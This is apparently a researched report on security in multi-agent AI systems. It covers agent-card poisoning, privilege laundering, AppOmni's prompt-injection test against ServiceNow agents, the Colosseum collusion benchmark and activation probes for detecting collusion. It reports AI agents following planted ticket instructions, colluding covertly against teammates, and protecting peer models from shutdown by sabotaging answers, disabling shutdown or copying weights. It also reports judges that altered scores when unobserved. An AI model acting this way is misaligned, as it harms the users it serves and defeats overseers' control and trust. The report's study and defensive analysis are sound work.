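Version 1.0 lets the owner of an agent sign its card. The owner computes a signature from the card's exact contents with a private key, and other programs check it with the matching public key. If someone changes the card's network address to divert tasks, the check fails. Signing is optional, and checking is recommended but not required.

A valid signature shows which key signed the card and that the card is unaltered. As Ghumare writes, the client still has to decide whether to trust the organization behind the key. The card's claims may also be false or manipulative, which matters because orchestrators often choose agents by their descriptions. At Eon, the orchestrator's model reads the card's text when it decides where to send a question. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* reports a demonstration in which a model treated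 such text as instructions.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could screen cards before an orchestrator reads them. They used the 310 real cards, then took 60 of the harmless ones and inserted ten kinds of manipulation into each. The table shows four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Suspicious or malicious real cards flagged (of 28) | Harmless real cards flagged (of 282) | Inserted manipulations caught (of 600) |
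|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88% |

GPT-5.5 had the best balance, although more than a third of its alarms on real cards were false. Claude Haiku caught every bad card but also flagged almost half of the good ones. Those differences are important for a service that reads thousands of cards from strangers. A company with 30 internal agents could just have someone read all 30 cards and reread them whenever one changes.

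Gateways are the natural place to record A2A traffic and enforce rules on it. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts one, agentgateway, that handles routing, policy and monitoring. For example, a gateway could block any request to the payments agent that didn't come from the orchestrator. There are no published figures on how much harm gateways prevent, and they can cause failures. One of Eon's agents sat behind a gateway that closed connections after 60 seconds, so every longer request failed until the engineers switched to streaming. A gateway records nothing when agents communicate outside the protocol, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

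A2A messages can carry data in named fields, so they can support the structured handoffs that Reid and colleagues recommend. The protocol doesn't define fields such as "amount still owed", so the two departments would have to agree on them.

Eon did something similar because readers couldn't check a plain answer. Its agents can attach the database query they ran, the sources and their age, and any caveats. Users can inspect the query, and the orchestrator adds a warning when the data is old. A monitor could use the same record to check an answer against its source. Schifter doesn't report whether wrong answers became less common. If an attachment is malformed, Eon's software discards it without an error and still shows the answer, so a monitor that relied on attachments would need to raise an alarm when one was missing.

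## How ServiceNow's agents could borrow each other's permissions

The records agent in the expense system has no permission to send money, but it can message the payments agent, which has that permission. If the payments agent pays because the records agent asked, the company's rule against payments by the records agent has no effect. The payments agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. From the requester's side, the same event is called privilege laundering.

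The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, so the problem is much older than language models. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version on Android phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location gets it through the settings app.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a compact definition. If *R* is the set of all permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, an agent that opens a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

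(user, resource) ∉ *R* and (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the human resources database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent is allowed to open the database because it also does administrative work, and it answers the employee.

### Why agents accept each other's requests

Borrowing a permission works only if the receiving agent treats the request as already approved, which language models tend to do. Reid and colleagues explain that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. In some systems, an agent that lacks a permission can also start a new agent that has it, instead of asking an existing one.

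The request can also begin as text in a document. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorized only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

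Something similar could happen in the expense system. Suppose a manager rejected an old claim, and an employee later adds a note to it saying that finance should now pay it. The records agent finds the note during a search and forwards it to the payments agent as a request.

| | Read past claims | Message the payments agent | Send money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Own claims only | No | No |
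| Records agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payments agent | No | Not applicable | Yes |

The log would show that the records agent read a claim and sent a message, and that the payments agent sent money. The table allows each agent to do what it did. Someone would find the violation only by tracing the payment back to the employee, who isn't allowed to order payments.

### What AppOmni demonstrated

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT support tickets and other internal requests. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can read and change the records of those requests. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security software for online business services, ran a test in which one Now Assist agent enlisted another to carry out instructions planted in a ticket (The Hacker News, November 2025).

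Now Assist's default settings let the agents find each other. Both language models that customers could choose supported a feature called agent discovery. Publishing an agent made it discoverable and put it in the same team as the other agents on its chat channel. When an agent couldn't finish a task alone, the software searched the team for one that could. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't know the components behind this exist.

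For the main test, Costello published two of ServiceNow's standard agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One summarized and categorized support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also set up an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket with instructions in the description.

When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the agent followed the instructions and brought in the record agent. The record agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, where the ordinary user could read them. In other tests, similar instructions gave a user the administrator role or sent records to an outside email address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) was turned on throughout.

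By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, who in this test was the administrator. The ticket agent borrowed the record agent's tools, and both used the administrator's access to serve the person who had written the ticket.

A common piece of security advice is that an agent should act with only its user's permissions. Now Assist's agents did, but this restriction was not enough because their instructions came from someone other than the user.

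Costello describes tests, not an attack on a customer, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of behavior. Still, ServiceNow didn't dispute the findings.

### ServiceNow's answer, and what has changed

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings. Costello didn't call it a software bug either, and blamed the default configuration. (AppOmni also found a separate vulnerability in ServiceNow's AI software that the company did patch, on October 30, 2025. ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.)

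According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* from mid-2026, a setting that makes every tool in a workflow run without supervision is off by default, as it was in 2025. The *Building AI Agents Guide*, from the same period, requires an access-control list for every agent, and data-access controls as well for an agent without a fixed user account. These rules can limit what a record agent may open, but they don't check who wrote the text it acts on.

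Some of these rules may predate AppOmni's report. It is unclear whether ServiceNow has changed the defaults that group agents into teams and make them discoverable, so a customer would have to check its own settings.

### What the log would contain

The table follows Costello's main test. Ticket A is the restricted ticket and ticket B is the one with the planted instructions.

| Action | Performed by | Allowed for the administrator? | Allowed for the author of ticket B? |
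|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket B | Ticket agent | Yes | Yes |
| Ask the record agent for help | Ticket agent | Yes | No |
| Read ticket A | Record agent | Yes | No |
| Copy A's contents into B | Record agent | Yes | No |
| Open ticket B | Author of ticket B | Yes | Yes |

A monitor that checked each action against the permissions in force would approve all five. Tracing the task back to the person who started it wouldn't help, because that person was the administrator, who may read both tickets. The monitor has to find that the request to copy ticket A came from ticket B, whose author can't read A. A trace could show this if it included what each agent read, but OpenTelemetry leaves that out by default.

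AppOmni recommends a simpler check, comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. An agent asked to categorize one ticket has little reason to edit records based on another. The check would catch Costello's test, but it might also flag an agent that looks up a related ticket for a good reason.

### How often an agent asks who wants the information

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested for privilege laundering with employees who asked only legitimate questions. An assistant agent passed the employee's planning question to a specialist agent for human resources, finance or security. The specialist could open a complete record, but the employee was allowed to see only its public fields. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs.

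The specialist could have used a tool to question the assistant, and the reply would have included the employee's identity and permissions. It used the tool in only six runs, always after opening the record. Its questions were about the work, such as which fiscal year applied, and never about what the employee was allowed to see.

The researchers deliberately left the system vulnerable. It didn't pass the employee's permissions along with the question, the specialist's instructions encouraged trust and complete answers, and the database hid no fields. The 78% leak rate is therefore not an estimate for ordinary companies. But all ten models tested leaked something, at rates from one run in nine to every run, so a company shouldn't rely on the model to make up for missing controls.

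The models did withhold some data. In the 30 human resources runs, the specialist never revealed anyone's pay, but performance ratings reached the employee in 21 of them. A company that tested only with salaries would have wrongly concluded that its agents respected permissions.

The leaks were also hard to find by searching for exact text. Each restricted field contained a unique marker, and searching the final answers for these markers found 32 of the 70 leaks. The others were paraphrases, such as "18% unfavorable variance" for a confidential forecast. Searching for a list of phrases written for these fields found 64, with no false alarms in the other 20 runs. An LLM judge decided what counted as a leak, so these figures measure agreement with the judge.

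Ma and colleagues found a related case in the traces behind the Berkeley study of failed runs. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, one agent needed access to a single service. Another agent with broader access looked up all the account passwords, which left passwords for nine services in the record of the run. The agents later got the right credential but didn't remove the passwords.

### Five remedies applied to the ServiceNow test

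The main remedies differ in what they would have done about the planted ticket.

| Remedy | Effect on Costello's test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that narrows at each handoff | Stops the copying if the administrator's request grants access only to ticket B | Every request needs an exact list of permissions |
| A fresh check at every privileged action | None if it checks the administrator, who may read both tickets | Up-to-date rules for every tool |
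| Credentials that name both agent and principal | Identifies the record agent and the administrator in the log, but doesn't stop the copying | Changes to older services that expect one name |
| Separate groups of agents | Keeps the ticket agent from reaching the record agent | Agents can't help one another with unplanned work |
| Human approval | Stops the copying if the administrator reads the request and refuses | Interruptions, and reviewers who approve by reflex |

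### Authority that narrows at each handoff

With narrowing, an agent can pass on only permissions that it received for the current task. Let *G*₀ be the set of actions that the principal allows for a task, and let *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on be what each later agent receives. The rule is

*G*₀ ⊇ *G*₁ ⊇ *G*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *G*ₙ

Since every set lies inside the one before it, no agent in the chain can do anything outside *G*₀. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, assuming that software outside the model verifies every credential.

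In the expense system, the orchestrator would give the records agent permission to look up a trip. If the records agent then asked for a payment, it could pass on only the permission to look up a trip. The payments agent would have no authority to pay for that request, although it sends money for other claims all day. (Narrowing wouldn't have prevented the double payment in Lisbon, because the orchestrator was allowed to request that transfer.)

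*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes one way to enforce the rule. Each agent signs the permissions it passes on. Before each action, the software follows the signatures back to the original grant and checks each handoff to confirm that nobody has widened or withdrawn the permissions. It repeats these checks each time, so a withdrawal during a task takes effect at the next action.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) measured how much narrowing permissions limits an agent that an attacker has taken over. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells controls for agents. In 2,000 simulated delegations, the captured agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions when agents shared one broad credential, and an average of 1.5 with narrowing. The simulation didn't include a language model. Narrowing also gave the captured agent exactly the access its task required, so the 1.5 mainly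 reflects how small the researchers made the tasks. It would be higher in a company that gave its agents broad tasks.

The checks add almost no delay. Each took about 2.6 microseconds in this test. *Access Control for Agentic AI* describes a separate system for A2A messages, which needed about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff in a test on 5,400 generated chains. By comparison, a model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to answer.

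The main difficulty is deciding what *G*₀ should contain, because an administrator who types "deal with this ticket" hasn't listed any permissions. *CAPMAS* (2026) proposes deriving them from the user's free text, but a mistake there would affect every later agent. The original problem returns if the permissions are too broad, and legitimate work is blocked if they are too narrow.

Popular software for building agents doesn't limit delegated authority by default. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits in any of them. The Model Context Protocol can restrict a credential to one server but doesn't narrow its permissions when one agent delegates to another.

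Narrowing also can't stop a combination of permitted actions from causing harm. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, several customer service agents could each pay a customer up to $20, and company policy capped the total at $40 per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the cap although every payment was within its limit. A shared running total, checked before each payment, reduced this to 0 of 20 runs in a retest. But in some of those runs, after the finance agent rejected a payment, another agent made it under its own authority.

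### Carrying the requester's permissions along

A2A authentication identifies the calling agent but not the person whose request started the chain. A credential can identify both. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a signed record that lists the agent, whoever granted its authority, the resource, the limits and an expiry date. If agents share credentials, as OpenAI's did in 2026, the agent named in the record may not be the one that used it.

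OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, already has an extension that can list everyone in a chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording the chain doesn't limit the authority passed along it, so an investigator could see who passed on too much, but the record wouldn't have stopped them. Many older services also accept only one identity per request. *CAPMAS* notes that a chain of several agents must then pose as a single user, or the request fails.

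The names help prevent misuse when software checks them before each action. Workday, which sells human resources and finance software, requires users who make requests through an agent to have access themselves to the tools the agent will use. An agent that works both for users and on its own needs a separate account for each kind of work. These rules would stop the employee who asked for everyone's salary, but not the planted ticket, because the administrator had access to everything involved.

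Ma and colleagues repaired their leaking system in a similar way. Every question to the specialist had to include the employee's identity and a list of the fields the employee could see. Ordinary software took these from the login session and the company's policy, so the assistant couldn't make them up. In 20 new runs, no restricted field reached the employee.

That result is encouraging, but 20 runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 16%. The retest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the ten models in the original 90 runs, so the two leak rates aren't directly comparable. Answers also counted as useful if they contained just one relevant keyword. In one run, the software rejected three badly formed questions to the finance specialist, and the assistant answered from the public directory instead. It told the employee that a budget allocation was pending,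 which was safe, but the specialist might have been allowed to say more.

### Separate teams and rules about paths

AppOmni advises companies to group agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. An agent that reads tickets from strangers then can't call one that edits records. This is probably the easiest fix for a ServiceNow customer, because it only requires changing settings. It doesn't help if the agent that reads the ticket can also edit records.

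Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, keeps the agents connected but restricts where information may go. It labels every agent, tool and database, and tracks information as it moves between them. It then applies fixed rules to allow a path, block it or ask the user. A company could use such a rule to keep text from a restricted ticket out of a ticket whose owner can't read the original.

SEAgent stopped every attack in the researchers' tests, including those that used one agent to reach another's tools. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. On tasks for several agents, it raised the share of goals achieved by up to 10.7% and used over 38% fewer tokens. An earlier defense that isolates tools from one another completed up to 34% fewer tasks. The researchers assumed that agents exceed their authority only when outside text prompts them to, so the tests don't cover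 leaks like those in Ma and colleagues' study, which happened without an attack. SEAgent also depends on someone labeling everything correctly.

### What a human approval covers

Costello's attacks worked only when the agents' tools ran without supervision. AppOmni therefore recommends that a person approve each use of tools that change records or send email. In the main test, the administrator would then have seen a request, unrelated to the task, to copy one ticket into another.

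The approval then has to apply only to the action and agent the person intended. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, studied this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One scenario tested whether one agent could use an approval that a person had given to another. Wang counted this as a violation under a rule adopted for the study, which does not appear on Claude Code's approval screen. When Wang replayed the recorded runs with a credential that named both the person and the agent, these violations no longer occurred.

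The credential gave almost no protection when the approved command had an effect not stated in its text. In one scenario, a developer approved a command to save a set of changes to a project. Wang had set up the project so that each save ran a script that could add other edited files. In 9 of 20 runs, the agent issued exactly the approved command, and the saved version included an edit that the developer hadn't meant to save.

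## Colosseum, a test for collusion among agents meant to cooperate

In the ServiceNow test, one agent misused another's permissions because an outsider had planted instructions in a ticket. Agents could also coordinate in ways that hurt their own team with no outsider involved. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this kind of collusion. Researchers usually study collusion among competitors, such as sellers who keep prices high, but the agents in Colosseum are supposed to work toward one shared score. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the figures here are from the November version unless noted.

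### A schedule with a known best answer

Each test is a distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP). Every agent makes at least one choice, each from a limited list of options, and a fixed formula turns all the choices into a total score. The agents exchange messages before choosing, and their shared aim is to get the highest total.

Suppose four departments each have an agent that books a day with the company's auditor. The auditor sees one department a day, and agents that pick the same day score nothing. The table shows how many points each day is worth to each agent.

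| Agent | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The best joint schedule gives C Monday, A Tuesday, B Wednesday and D Thursday, for 34 points. Suppose A and B privately agree to take Monday and Thursday, their favorite days, and A tells C that Tuesday is taken. C settles for Friday and D takes Wednesday. The total falls to 8 + 8 + 2 + 6 = 24.

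Overall regret is the distance from the best possible total. With *F* for the total score, *x*\* for the best set of choices and *x* for the actual one,

overall regret = *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*) = 34 − 24 = 10

A and B gained 2 points between them, and C and D lost 12. Nakamura and colleagues count a coalition's choices as collusive when those choices lower the group's total score by at least a chosen amount, Δ.

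To see who benefits, they also calculate a regret for each agent. This is the best score that agent *i* could have had, given what everyone else chose, minus the score it got:

δᵢ = max *r*ᵢ(any option for *i*, others unchanged) − *r*ᵢ(*x*)

coalition advantage = mean δ outside the coalition − mean δ inside it

A and B have no regret, since each got its favorite day. D has none either, because Wednesday was the best day left. C could have had Tuesday for 6 points but got 2, so its regret is 4. Mean regret is 2 outside the coalition and 0 inside, which gives a coalition advantage of 2. A positive number means the coalition did better than the others.

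The formula does not detect a coalition that simply takes the best options. If A and B had taken the same two days without lying about Tuesday, C would have booked Tuesday and the total would have been 28, which is still 6 points below the best schedule. But no agent could have improved its own score by changing its choice alone, so the coalition advantage would have been zero. The formula does detect outsiders who choose badly, perhaps because someone misled them. Overall regret detects both problems.

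### What the agents were told

Colosseum has three environments. In one, modeled on the work-tracking software Jira, each agent acts for an engineer and claims one task or skips. The cost of a task depends on the engineer's skills and free hours, which only that agent knows, and the team loses points for duplicate claims. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while one agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. In the third, agents schedule meetings.

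The main experiment covered 19 models, with ten randomly generated setups and two runs of each. It compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, all the agents used one public channel.
- In the unprompted condition, two agents also had a private channel, which the researchers described to them neutrally. They had the same cooperative instructions as everyone else.
- In the prompted condition, the two agents had the private channel and an added instruction that began "You are part of a secret coalition with some other agents." It told them to maximize the coalition's combined score.

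What the paper calls emergent collusion is collusion in the unprompted condition. Its definition uses a weight, λ, that runs from 0 for an agent that cares only about the group's score to 1 for an agent that cares only about the coalition's:

*F*λ = (1 − λ) *F*group + λ *F*coalition

Collusion is emergent if the instructions set λ to 0 but the agents behave as though it were higher. The researchers use λ to describe what they observe, and the models never calculate it.

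Companies rarely give two agents a secret channel, but agents can make their own, as OpenAI's did in 2026 with a message board.

### Why the study measures both talk and action

An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, and the coalition advantage measured what the agents did. The paper uses the two measures to distinguish three cases, which it illustrates with a classroom where agents should be making posters but two would rather prank the teacher.

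| Type | Private messages | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct collusion | The two plan the prank | One pranks the teacher and the other helps |
| Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" | The two plan the prank | Both make posters |
| Hidden collusion | Vague talk about having some fun | One pranks the teacher and the other helps |

A monitor that read only the messages would raise a false alarm in the second case and miss the third. Researchers also look for signs of collusion in agents' internal activations, partly because agents can collude without showing it in their messages.

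The main results compare each model with its own control runs.

| Change from the control runs | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The evidence is weak for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that the private channel alone produces mostly hidden collusion. If the channel had no effect, random variation would still raise the advantage in about half the models, and the chance of a rise in 11 or more would be 32%. The chance of a rise in 15 or more, the number in the prompted condition, would be about 1%. An appendix also reports that the private channel raised judge scores by about half a point on average but did not reliably raise the coalition advantage. The study therefore shows convincingly that many models collude when told to, but much less clearly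 that they do so unprompted.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge's score is an average over three prompts. The first is about whether collusion occurred, and the other two are about whether agents tried to influence or deceive agents on other channels. On the first prompt's scale, a 2 means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation", so a small rise may not indicate anything wrong.

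In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, an agent tells another, Milhouse, that it is claiming a high-priority poster task that suits its skills, suggests tasks that would suit Milhouse, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. Most managers would be pleased to read such a message, which shows how little can separate collusion from ordinary cooperation. In the prompted example, the agents plan to keep nudging the others toward the heavy poster work while they themselves go off to prank the teacher.

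Style may affect the score too. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and its score did not change when it got the private channel. Models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote longer messages and were more willing to coordinate. The control runs had no private messages for the judge to read, which could also account for some of the rise.

In an earlier version of the paper, the judge missed collusion that showed up in the actions of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it reported collusion by two Kimi K2 models that their actions didn't support. In the latest version, models with a larger rise in judge score tended to have a slightly smaller rise in coalition advantage (the correlation was −0.24 unprompted and −0.14 prompted), but with only 19 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. These results give no evidence that a company could use the judge's score to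 predict which agents will gain at the others' expense.

### Which coalitions succeeded, and what stopped them

In the hospital environment, the researchers gave coalitions different goals. Coalitions that included the provisioner usually succeeded because it controlled supplies that everyone needed. When told to favor themselves without harming the total, these coalitions usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with no collusion, so a manager who looked only at the hospitals' total performance would not have noticed the collusion. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to help themselves and often failed.

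Coalitions also tried to persuade the other agents, and false claims worked best when they were hard to check. Claiming authority or offering favors was riskier, because the colluders sometimes both went for the same task and made the result worse.

Colosseum tested two defenses. In one, covering 40 pairs of Jira runs with prompted collusion, a second model read the private channel and posted any secret coordination on the public one. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 6.1, so the audit very probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The auditing model was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whether or not it affected anyone else, so it would also flag many useful agreements.

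The second defense addressed false claims that a colleague was unavailable. When agents could see an unalterable record of that colleague's real schedule, the number who believed the claim fell from 8 of 40 to none. In the auditor example, C could have checked the auditor's calendar and seen that the auditor was free on Tuesday.

### Collusion, similar choices and ordinary cooperation

A company testing its own agents this way would usually lack the table of points. Colosseum can calculate the best total by trying every combination, but nobody knows the best possible way to handle a month of expense claims. As a substitute, the paper allows a comparison with the same team in normal operation. A company could run identical tasks with and without a private channel, provided that the tasks can be repeated and the results don't vary too much from run to run.

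The tests are also simpler than most work. Agents make one round of decisions, with no long projects or delayed consequences, and most teams consist of copies of a single model.

Collusion is also hard to detect when agents run on the same model. If two such purchasing agents keep choosing the same supplier, they may have agreed on it, or the model may simply prefer that supplier's kind of offer. Idowu and colleagues call telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents for collusion. They suggest replaying a task with the messages altered or removed. If both agents still choose the supplier, their messages probably weren't the cause.

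If the pattern disappears, the messages mattered, but the agents may not have been colluding, because agents that sensibly divide up the work also need to talk. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the result with what the principal wanted. Agents are cooperating if they agree on a schedule that gets the auditor to all four departments on good days. They are colluding if the schedule gives A and B their favorite days and leaves C worse off, even if the messages look much the same. Replays can also miss collusion that needs no messages. Idowu and colleagues cite simulated pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without communicating.

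### Measures borrowed from human institutions

Regulators and companies have long used methods to deal with collusion among people, and Idowu and colleagues propose versions of these for agents. Some hinder collusion or help detect it, regardless of what the agents want. Others work only if an agent responds to the prospect of reward or punishment.

| Measure | Version for agents | Does it depend on what agents want? |
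|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Log messages, actions, and every use of shared memory | No |
| Random audits | Examine some tasks in full, without warning | Only for deterrence |
| Rotation | Change agents' partners, model versions and overseers | No |
| Separate oversight | Keep the team that tunes the agents from setting the alarm thresholds | No |
| Sanctions | Lower an agent's score, or restrict its access | Only for deterrence |
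| Leniency | Spare or reward the first agent to report collusion | Yes |

Rotating staff helps prevent collusion partly because new colleagues have no shared history and may not go along with a scheme. Replacing one copy of a model with another removes the shared history, if the copies don't share a memory, but the new copy has the same tendencies. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend mixing models from different developers, which also makes the agents less likely to make similar choices.

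A fine deters a person who remembers it and wants to avoid another. A program that learns from rewards can respond similarly. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. But a language model doesn't learn from a penalty unless someone retrains it or puts the penalty in the text it reads. Sanctions also need a stable target, but a developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly modified copy that has a clean record.

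The best test of sanctions on language models comes from simulated markets. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing firms and decided how much of each product to make. Left alone, the firms often divided the market between them, and collusion was severe in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% in a third set of 90 runs, where a program published the rules and penalties, checked the market results for signs of collusion, imposed the penalties and recorded everything in a log that nobody could rewrite.

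Those agents were told to make a profit, so a penalty affected something they were already pursuing. The agents in the expense system have no profits to lose. A company could give them a score and threaten to lower it, but it would first have to test whether this changes their behavior. The failure of the written ban is probably more relevant to teams. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* similarly reports that, in two games, most of 12 models accepted secret collusion tools that the researchers had explicitly described as unfair and harmful to others. Those agents were also competitors, so neither study shows how often members of a cooperative team would ignore such a warning.

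Leniency is the hardest measure to transfer. It depends on an agent knowing that it is colluding, and an agent that picked up the pattern in training may not know. A reward for reporting could also encourage false reports, or lead agents to take turns colluding and informing on each other.

### Models that protect other models

Separate oversight is harder to arrange when the overseer is also a language model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown, although their instructions didn't ask them to. The tested models had only learned about past interactions with the other model. Some deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy the other model's weights (the numbers that define it) to another server. The rate of such behavior reached 99% in some conditions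 and was higher when the other model had been cooperative.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a form of collusion that matters to anyone who uses an LLM judge. Models grading another model sometimes scored it accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was.

Peer preservation differs from the collusion in Colosseum because the protected model doesn't have to do anything in return. It may not be specific to AI. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, confirmed the behavior and the effect of past cooperation. But the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an agent that might be shut down, which looks more like a general reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty among AI systems. Either could bias an AI judge, so a company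 might be better off not telling the judge whose work it is grading or what will happen if the score is low.

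## Detecting collusion from the agents' internal activations

A colluding agent's public messages can look like ordinary work. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes a committee of four agents choosing between fixing security holes in a state's voting software before the next election and accepting the vendor's assurance that all is well. Two of the agents, Ursula and Amara, have secret instructions to favor the vendor, and they privately agree to play down the risk. Ursula then tells the committee that an attack would work only under special conditions and that the vendor's option is "both technically and operationally prudent." Anyone who read only the public discussion would take this for an independent expert opinion.

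In some systems there may be no text to read, because the agents pass activations directly to one another. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents. Researchers have therefore tried to detect collusion from the activations themselves.

### From activations to a score for the group

At each of its layers, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. In the open model Qwen3-32B, the list has 5,120 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. If *z* is the list of activations, rescaled so that every entry has the same average and spread, and *d* is the list of weights, the agent's score is

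*s* = *d* · *z* = *d*₁*z*₁ + *d*₂*z*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*z*ₙ

Researchers record activations from agents they have told to collude and from honest agents, then fit the weights that best separate the two groups. A high score means that an agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data, but it doesn't show what causes the resemblance.

Collusion takes at least two agents, so a monitor has to combine their scores. Suppose four agents score 3.0, 2.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The simplest group score is the highest one, 3.0. Another is the average of the top two minus the average of the rest, or 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3. If the agents scored 3.0, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6, the first group score would still be 3.0, but the second would fall to 0.25. The second method therefore filters out anything that raises every agent's score, such as an alarming document that all four have read. It also assumes that exactly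 two agents are colluding.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested those two methods and three others in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. One of the three feeds several features of the four scores, such as their range and variance, into a second classifier. Another gives a classifier the agents' full activations, sorted by score. The last doesn't use the probe and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another. The figures here are from the December version of the paper, which first appeared in April 2026.

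Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts, each with four agents:

- In the committee scenarios, the agents discuss a choice for three rounds and then vote. There are 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine and finance. Each has an honest run and a run in which two agents secretly agree to push the worse option.
- The unfamiliar work tasks include code review, stock recommendations and news coverage. In one, a programmer submits code with a hidden security hole, and a reviewer who is in on it comments only on style.
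- In the blackjack game, one agent keeps track of the cards and signals the count to a partner through casual table talk. Each pair invents its own code. For one pair, a question meant a low count and an enthusiastic remark meant a high one.

The researchers trained each model's probe only on committee runs and then applied it unchanged to the other two parts. They report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *C* is the score of a randomly chosen collusion run and *H* the score of a randomly chosen honest run, then

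AUROC = P(*C* > *H*) + ½ P(*C* = *H*)

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every collusion run above every honest run has an AUROC of 1.

| Model | Committees | Unfamiliar work tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
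| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The upper ends of these ranges slightly overstate the performance a company could expect, because it would have to choose a method before it knew the results. Comparing the agents' activations with one another was the best method for GPT-OSS on both unfamiliar parts, but the worst for the other three models on the work tasks.

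A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most collusion when it is set to raise few false alarms. With Llama, the model with the best results, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion on the unfamiliar work tasks when the researchers set the alarm to go off in 1% of honest runs. That figure is rough because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, no part of the benchmark has enough honest runs to measure a 1% rate.

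The probes detected collusion in the blackjack runs much better than most LLM judges did. As a judge, Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusion runs. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 20, but also all 20 honest runs. When the researchers described card counting to it and showed it examples, it made no mistakes. With examples from the committee scenarios instead, which is closer to what the probes had, it caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs with no false alarms. A strong judge can therefore read these codes if the people using it know what to tell it to look for.

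### The missing comparison

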